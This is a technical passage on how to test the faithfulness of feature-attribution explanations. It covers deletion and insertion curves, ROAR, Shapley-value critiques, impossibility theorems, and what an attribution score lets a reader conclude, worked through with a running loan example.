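Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a neural network's prediction, so they can't check an explanation against a correct answer. Most tests instead compare the explanation with the model's behavior. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked features should change the output more than removing the others. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model does. The most common measures of faithfulness are deletion and insertion curves.

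### How the curves work

A deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important.
2. Remove the top feature, run the model and record the output.
3. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the output fell sharply early on. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the features back in the same order, so a large area is good.

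Occlusion ranks the loan applicant's payment record first (c, a, b), while her Shapley values rank income and home ahead of it (a, b, c). When zeros replace the deleted features, the deletion curve is 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 for the occlusion ranking and 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 for the Shapley ranking. The table gives the area under each curve, calculated as the average output over the three steps, and includes a third ranking.

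| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| a, b, c | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| a, c, b | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The Shapley ranking has a better deletion score than the occlusion ranking. But the ranking a, c, b has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. As in the preservation and deletion games, the best pair to keep differs from the best pair to remove, so no single ranking of her features is best on both curves.

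The curves use only the order of the features. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same curve as scores of 30, 30 and 1, so a good result doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are right.

### Tests that favour their own removal rule

The test has to remove features too, so it needs a removal rule of its own. Here are the deletion areas for the first two rankings with other stand-ins:

| Stand-in used by the test | c, a, b | a, b, c |
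|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Marginal removal | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Conditional removal | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| A homeowner with an irregular income and missed payments | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The last row reverses the first. If every removed feature takes the homeowner's value, max(a, b) never falls below 1, so only the payment record can lower the score. Shapley values computed with the same stand-in are 0, 0 and 0.2, so they also rank the payment record first. Each test therefore favours the explanation that uses the same stand-in, so we can't use these tests to choose a stand-in.

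Covert and colleagues measured this effect on 100 MNIST digits. Their curves record the network's loss instead of a probability, so a good explanation makes the loss rise quickly and gets a high deletion score. The table compares Shapley explanations built with three removal rules. The surrogate approximates conditional removal.

| Stand-in used by the test | Explanation built on zeros | Built on marginal removal | Built on the surrogate |
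|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 6.797 | 4.443 |
| Surrogate | 0.466 | 1.451 | 3.151 |
| New model trained with missing features | 0.690 | 1.781 | 3.728 |

When the test replaces removed features with zeros, explanations built on zeros score more than twice as high as those built on the surrogate. When the test uses the surrogate instead, explanations built on zeros score about a seventh as high as those built on the surrogate. The insertion scores follow much the same pattern, except that when the test uses zeros, explanations built on marginal removal do about as well as those built on zeros (0.125 and 0.134, where lower is better).

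The third test also favours the surrogate, even though nobody used the new model to build an explanation. The new model is trained with missing features, so it too approximates conditional removal. Covert and colleagues add that this test measures how much information the chosen pixels contain, not how the original network uses them.

An explanation can use the same removal rule as the test and still score poorly. In the surrogate test, leave-one-out scores built on the surrogate got only 0.426, compared with 3.151 for Shapley values. The curves are therefore useful for comparing summary techniques that share a removal rule, though even that comparison may be biased towards Shapley values. Covert and colleagues think Shapley values do well because the curves, like the Shapley formula, cover subsets of every size.

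### The search for a neutral stand-in

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores for ResNet-50, an image network. They found that the ranking depended heavily on the values used to replace the deleted features.

They also show that the problem exists in a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + constant. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order sorts the features by wᵢxᵢ, as occlusion and RISE do. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by the largest weight is then optimal. The sign in this part of their proof seems wrong, because positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weight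 gives the smallest area under the deletion curve. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on how the test changes the features.

The insertion rankings for ResNet-50 were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. An insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of the stand-in, so a method does well if it gets the network out of this unfamiliar state quickly. This is missingness bias in the test instead of the explanation. Deletion starts with the intact photograph and gets most of its score while the image is still fairly normal.

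A good replacement for deleted pixels would remove information without making the image unfamiliar to the network, but none of the existing replacements tested met both conditions. Generated patches can restore the information that the test is meant to remove. For example, if a network recognises a husky by the surrounding snow and the test deletes that snow, the generator can fill the gap with more snow.

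To fix this, they design one stand-in image for each network. A search procedure adjusts the image until the network's second-to-last layer outputs values as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail found in typical photographs. For a given degree of unfamiliarity, this image removed more information than the other stand-ins.

Some of that advantage comes from how it was measured, because Picard and colleagues calculated both properties from the network's own activations, which the search had pushed towards zero. The image is also designed to be empty for the network when it fills the whole frame, so a patch of it in the middle of a photograph may not be. No one has shown that a stand-in that does better on these measures also picks out better explanations.

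Another proposed way to reduce the dependence on the stand-in is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. Picard and colleagues tested this combined score with 10 stand-ins and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods still changed depending on the stand-in.

### Training an explanation to do well on the test

Møller and colleagues use the test as the training objective for the mask network described earlier. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four image networks, their method's average combined score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for plain gradients. But it came fifth on VGG16, one of the four networks, scoring 0.139 below RISE.

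They also checked whether the result depends on the stand-in. For another of the networks, ConvNeXt, the combined scores were:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask network | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, but the mask network was also trained on noise, zeros and blur. A replacement not used in its training, such as a generated patch, would be a harder test.

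A different check gives more independent evidence. Møller and colleagues randomised the weights of the explained network and recomputed the explanations. The new rankings had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.05), so the method responds to the network. If it had simply learned to outline the main object in each photograph, the rankings would have stayed much the same. This check can detect an explanation that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

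### Retraining after deletion

A drop in a deletion curve can come from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the two with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (Sara Hooker, the first author, is not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch about permutation.)

1. Explain the original network's output for every training and test image.
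2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five training runs each time.

An explanation does well if accuracy falls quickly. Testing 18 methods on three datasets this way means training 1,350 networks.

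One result shows why they thought retraining was worth the extra computation. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs but 0.5% accurate after a random 90% of the pixels were deleted. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information for a fairly good classifier, and most of the original network's loss of accuracy was due to the pictures being unfamiliar.

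Three common gradient methods did worse than a random ranking in this test. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained networks, not the network that the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the ROAR score as mainly an indicator of the key features in the dataset. In the copied-feature example, the model outputs a, and b always equals a. A correct explanation ranks a first, but if we delete a and retrain, the new model uses b and loses no accuracy. An explanation that wrongly ranks b first gets the same score.

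Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They suggest looking for a sudden drop when the last copy of the information is removed. That drop would show that features a and b contain the same information, but not which of them the original model used.

### Why blurred maps do well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an explanation can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. Their example has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. An explanation ranks the first pixel higher for some models and the second higher for others. If we process its output so that the first pixel always ranks higher, the explanation no longer depends on the model. But deletion now always removes the pixel that determines the label, so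 the ROAR score is the best possible.

The same thing can happen with real images. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a bird dataset, without using any explanation to choose the pixels. The retrained network was 71% accurate when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% accurate when they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. A ranking that groups its top pixels together therefore has an advantage, whether or not it reflects the model.

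Blurring an explanation's map groups the pixels in this way and can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. Before blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its maps brought their ROAR result level with those of two methods with smoother maps.

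Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since blurring can average out noise and make the existing information easier to use. But the random rectangles contain no such information, so the shape of the deleted area matters by itself. Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR and reporting each map's total variation, a measure of its roughness, next to its score.

### Models with known reasons

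We can check explanations of the loan model because we wrote its formula. Researchers can do the same with other models whose reasons they already know, as Lopardo and Garreau did with simple text classifiers. On the loan model, occlusion misses two of the three features, while Shapley values identify all three but can't show that income and home are interchangeable.

Planting a reason in the data is less reliable than planting it in the model, because a trained model may not use the features that the researcher had in mind. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR illustrates this. They generated 16 features,

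xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10,

where the label is 1 if z is positive, aᵢ is nonzero only for the first four features, and the rest is noise. They then fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell almost at once. With retraining, it stayed level until those 12 features were gone, which Hooker and colleagues take as the correct verdict.

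However, all 16 features share the noise term η. Least squares will almost always give the 12 "uninformative" features nonzero weights, because they reveal η and so let the linear model subtract it from the other four. Removing them then damages the original model, which depends on them. ROAR is right that the ranking is a poor guide to the data, but the result of the test without retraining was at least partly correct about the model.

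A planted model avoids this ambiguity, but it is usually much simpler than the model that needs explaining, so a method that passes on a three-term formula may still fail on a large network. Failing on the formula is nonetheless a reason to doubt the method.

### Sufficiency and consistency

Dasgupta and colleagues test explanations on real inputs instead of altered ones, so their measures don't need a removal rule. Besides sufficiency, which matches an anchor's precision, they define

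consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x)), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x,

where x′ is drawn from the inputs that arise in use.

Suppose an image classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency depends on the other pictures that receive this explanation, while sufficiency depends on every picture with a zebra in it, including one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

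For the loan model, suppose the explanation for each decision is the feature with the highest occlusion score. Among the twenty past applicants, this feature is the clean payment record for the six who have all three features, who are all approved, and for the two who have only a clean record, who are refused. The consistency of this explanation for an approved applicant is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Ten people have a clean record and eight of them are approved, so its sufficiency is 0.8. Both figures show that a clean record does not determine the decision. "Steady income" would have a sufficiency of 1.

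Consistency also equals the accuracy of a reader who sees only the explanation and guesses each label as often as it occurs with that explanation. Always picking the most likely label would reduce the reader's mistakes, but by at most half.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed starting value, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same prediction. LIME has no such guarantee. This favours SHAP only weakly, because an explanation that merely repeated the model's output would also be perfectly consistent. Consistency is also hard to measure when nearly every input has its own explanation, as often happens with numerical scores, because few inputs share an explanation and can be compared. Sufficiency is hard to apply to a list of scores because it's unclear which other inputs the list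 is supposed to describe.

### Asking people to predict the model

Another test is whether people predict the model's output better after seeing explanations, as in the studies of anchors and LIME described earlier. This test measures the explanation and the reader's understanding of it together. Covert and colleagues cite a study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations, although SHAP is perfectly consistent. A poor result can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or only hard to read, and the tests on the model help show which.

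### A testing routine

1. **Write down the question first.** Decide whether the explanation should describe this model or the information in the data, and choose the removal rule to match.
2. **Try the method on a planted model.** A short formula is enough if it includes two features that can replace each other, two that only work together, and one that the formula ignores.
3. **Draw both curves on a few hundred inputs.** Use the explanation's own removal rule and at least one very different rule. If the method wins only with its own rule, report that.
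4. **Add controls.** Compare the explanation with a random ranking and, for images, with random rectangles and a blurred copy of its own map. If the blurred copy wins, the test may be rewarding smoothness.
5. **Randomise the model's weights.** An explanation that hardly changes is not describing the model.
6. **Measure sufficiency on real cases.** This suits rules and short lists of features. Draw the cases from the setting in which people will use the explanation.
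7. **Retrain only for questions about the data.** ROAR can help someone decide which columns are worth collecting, but it can't show which of two copied columns an existing model reads.
8. **Keep one test out of the training.** If a method was tuned on deletion curves, judge it by something else.
9. **Test the people who will use it.** Have them predict the model's output before and after they see explanations, and include cases that the model gets wrong.

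## What an explanation allows its reader to conclude

An applicant who learns that her steady income scored 0.3 will probably infer more from it, for example that the model used her income, that she would not get the loan without it, or that a steady income makes people repay. Whether the score supports such a conclusion depends on the removal rule, the explained quantity and the summary technique, and some conclusions are not supported by any choice of these.

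### Did the model use this feature?

With baseline values or marginal removal, a nonzero occlusion score, Shapley value or Banzhaf value shows that the model's output depends on the feature. If the model ignored the feature, all three scores would be zero. (An estimate from a sample of subsets can still differ from zero by chance.)

Neither conditional removal nor an anchor supports this conclusion. Conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never uses if it copies one that the model does use. In the loan example, "no missed payments" could qualify as an anchor even though the decision never depends on it.

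Even with marginal removal, the model may depend on a feature only for inputs that almost never occur, as the random forest did in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

### Would changing it change the decision?

All three of the loan applicant's features have positive Shapley values, yet no single change reverses her approval, so a positive value doesn't imply that changing that feature alone would reverse the decision. In occlusion with a baseline, the payment record's score of 0.2 is exactly how far the model's output for her falls if the record takes the baseline value and nothing else changes. The score doesn't show the effect of any other change, or of several changes together.

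*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives an example with one feature. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and her x has a Shapley value of 2. She might conclude that raising x would increase her output, but 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it.

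Another of the paper's examples is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, the expected output is zero whenever one of them is missing. Each of the d features therefore has a Shapley value of f(x)/d, whatever its own value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But raising the first feature by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 10.

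### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem applies to scores with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a set of comparison inputs. For Shapley values, this is the efficiency axiom.
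- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include models that behave in any way of interest near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Some comparison inputs must also lie outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about.

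The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model whose only input is a person's savings. By completeness, the score for her savings is the model's output for her minus its average output. If both are 0.6, the score is zero, whether a small increase in her savings would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. If we changed the average by altering the outputs only for people with very different savings, her score would change even though the model's behavior near her savings stayed the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

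Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's conclusion as a statistical test. Suppose she must decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Her specificity is the probability that she recognises a rising output, and her sensitivity is the probability that she recognises a falling one, each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

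Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all.

This is a worst-case result, so real models could be easier to interpret. But the errors can also be common among simple models. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and comparison inputs whose average is 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The score, a/4 − 1, and the slope, 2a − 1, have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a wider family of such models.

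They also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets. They tested whether someone could use the scores to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and to find features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the image results may not apply to larger regions.

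### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't apply to linear models, where a feature's score reveals its coefficient. They also don't rule out using gradients to measure the effect of very small changes. The proof assumes features with a continuous range of values, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few values. It doesn't cover the loan model, because that model's columns are yes-or-no.

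The main theorem does not cover occlusion, Banzhaf values and LIME because they are not complete, but the earlier examples show that they can still be unreliable. Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to completeness because, together with the rule that ignored features score zero, it fully determines the scores of any model that uses only one feature. They consider this too restrictive, and their own framework keeps only linearity.

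SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores. The proof relies on equally good models in which the features rank differently. If one training run produces a model that relies on income and the next produces one that relies on savings, no single ranking of those features can be right for both models. An explanation of last year's model may therefore be wrong for a retrained version with the same accuracy.

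### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model to find out. If the loan applicant asks whether she would still be approved without a steady income, one run is enough. The model returns f(0, 1, 1) = 0.9, so she would still be approved.

A feature with a continuous range needs more runs, because a response could occur anywhere in the range. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. If some change of up to δ moves the output by at least ε, then n randomly chosen values detect this with probability

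1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

There are no false alarms, because the output never changes if the model doesn't respond to the feature. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the response 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

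This approach answers only the question that the analyst thought of asking. Attribution scores can still suggest which questions to try first.

### Does a score of zero mean that the model ignores the feature?

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined eligibility rules for cancer trials and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. This doesn't follow, because a zero can also result from redundancy or the choice of baseline, as earlier examples showed, or occur when positive and negative contributions cancel.

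Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example of this. Their model has two yes-or-no features and these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consider the input (1, 1). When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ alone determines the prediction. With all four inputs equally likely, u is 0.75 for the empty set, 1 for {x₁}, 1.25 for {x₂} and 1 for both. Adding x₁ first raises u by 0.25, and adding it second lowers u by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25. A reader would probably conclude that only x₂ mattered. Switching between marginal and conditional removal doesn't change these values, because the two rules agree when the features are independent, as they are here.

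If adding a feature can never lower u, a Shapley value of zero shows that adding that feature to any subset leaves u unchanged, because its contributions cannot cancel. This result holds only for the chosen stand-ins for removed features.

### Irrelevant features with higher scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raised the general objection a year earlier in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a sufficient set of features from which none can be dropped. They report that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones, and can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

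Later papers extended the criticism. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong ranking can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. According to *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), an irrelevant feature can even have the largest score in absolute value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in models whose output changes smoothly, so the problem isn't limited to small tables of values.

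One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples can be restated as a loan decision. A lender checks only home ownership if an applicant has a steady income, and only her payment record if she doesn't. An applicant with a steady income and a clean record rents her home, so the lender refuses her. Her income and her renting are enough for the refusal, and her payment record is irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely and approval counted as 1, the Shapley values are −0.25 for income, −0.375 for renting and 0.125 for the payment record.

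The 0.125 correctly explains part of why her output differs from the average, since knowing only that her record is clean raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.75. But it is misleading as an account of what the lender checked in her case. Most applicants would probably read it that way, so the criticism matters even though the calculation is right.

### Replies and a different quantity to explain

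The 2024 paper by Létoffé and colleagues and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both attribute the misleading scores to the choice of u, not to the Shapley value itself. This is a narrower criticism than the title of the critics' 2023 paper suggests. To fix the scores, both papers keep the Shapley formula but set u(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and to 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the refused renter, income and renting score 0.5 each, and the payment record scores 0. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contributions cancel, and a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

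However, the new scores reflect only a feature's effect on the decision. For the original loan applicant they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Her payment record gets 0 because it cannot affect her approval, even though it adds 0.2 to her score. The new scores are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a prediction. They are also harder to compute. For some kinds of circuit, a fast algorithm can compute the usual Shapley values, but computing the new scores is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general algorithm or expects to find one.

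Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, setting u(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same, which is the precision of an anchor. On six small decision trees, the *shap* software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree. This never happened with the new u, but the change offers no guarantee. For the refused renter, it only reverses the signs of the scores, so her payment record still gets a nonzero score, −0.125.

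For larger models, the program nuSHAP tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs, so a score of zero means only that the sample contained no evidence of relevance. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris data, 0.37 on the census data and 0.00 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two programs explain different quantities.

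Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its wide use and to discoveries published in leading journals, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions drawn with SHAP. A finding since confirmed by experiment doesn't depend on the SHAP scores that suggested it, so the case for reassessment is strongest where the scores are the only evidence.

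### Evidence from something that is absent

A model can also respond to something missing from the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (*What is Missing?*, 2026) say that a neuron in a neural network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. The neuron needs a negative connection from a detector for that concept and a positive signal from elsewhere. For example, a network may recognise an Irish setter partly by its snout and feet and partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts.

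Suppose a neuron computes 3 × (red coat) − 2 × (spaniel snout), where each term in brackets is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 otherwise. For a photograph of a setter, the result is 3. Covering the coat lowers the result to 0, but the photograph has no spaniel snout to cover. Occlusion and any other method that only removes parts of this photograph will therefore attribute the result only to the coat.

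Hesse and colleagues propose explaining the same output on images of other classes. For a spaniel with a red coat, the neuron's output is 1, and covering the snout raises it to 3, so the snout's occlusion score is −2. The negative score suggests that the snout's absence counts as evidence for "setter", but it isn't proof, because attribution scores can be noisy. An analyst who can see inside the network can also search for images that minimize the neuron's activation.

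Both ideas were tested on a small hand-built network whose output rises with left-to-right motion and falls with right-to-left motion. Standard explanations showed only that left-to-right motion raises the output, while the new ones also showed that right-to-left motion lowers it.

The effect of a missing feature is easier to test in a table than in a text, because the table has a column for the feature even when it is absent. An applicant with no home has a 0 in that column, and changing it to a 1 shows whether the 0 affected the prediction. Similarly, the empty pixels in the gap at the top of a handwritten four can be filled with ink. A text has no such place for a missing word. If a spam filter classifies a message as legitimate because it contains no links, inserting a link will reveal this, while deleting words will not.

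### Does the feature cause the outcome in the world?

No removal rule or summary technique can show by itself that changing a feature in the world would change the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts whether a building is on fire from whether fire engines are parked outside. Every method will give the fire engines a high score, but sending them away would not put out the fire.

Some methods add causal knowledge to the calculation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes asymmetric Shapley values, which can be restricted to orders that add causes before their effects. If we assume that a steady income leads people to buy homes, income must always be added before home ownership. The loan applicant's scores then change from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0 and 0.2. The new scores still describe the lender's model rather than repayment,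 and they are not evidence for the causal claim, because the calculation assumed it.

Showing that owning a home makes people repay would take an experiment, or borrower data and defensible assumptions about what else affects repayment. Sarpong and Commey note that studies rarely state such assumptions and that the data satisfy them even less often.

### What a report of an explanation should state

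*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In a separate case, managers at one company judged a model useful because its top features matched their intuitions. Explanations also depend on the method used. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

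A report should therefore contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation and see which conclusions it supports.

| Item | What to state | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and question | The version of the model and what the reader wants to know | The current lending model; why this applicant scored higher than someone with none of the three features |
| Features | What counts as one feature, and which features nearly copy each other | Three columns, with no copies |
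| Removal rule | The stand-ins, or the data and method that supply them | Zeros: an irregular income, a rented home and missed payments |
| Explained quantity | The definition of u and its values for the full and empty inputs | The score, not the decision; 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Summary technique | The method and its settings, such as LIME's kernel width or an anchor's τ and δ | Shapley values: 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 |
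| Samples | The number of subsets and model runs, and the spread between repeats | All eight subsets, so no sampling error |
| Checks | Other removal rules, tests on planted models and direct queries, including any that failed | Marginal removal gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10; losing income or home alone leaves the score at 0.9, and losing both lowers it to 0.3 |

The share of a prediction credited to each feature depends on which features are listed. If the lender's table held a second copy of the home-ownership column and the model used the largest of the three values, every real applicant would get the same score as before, but the 0.6 would be split three ways. Income's share would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the two home columns would together get 0.4. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same decisions because one of them left out a duplicate column.
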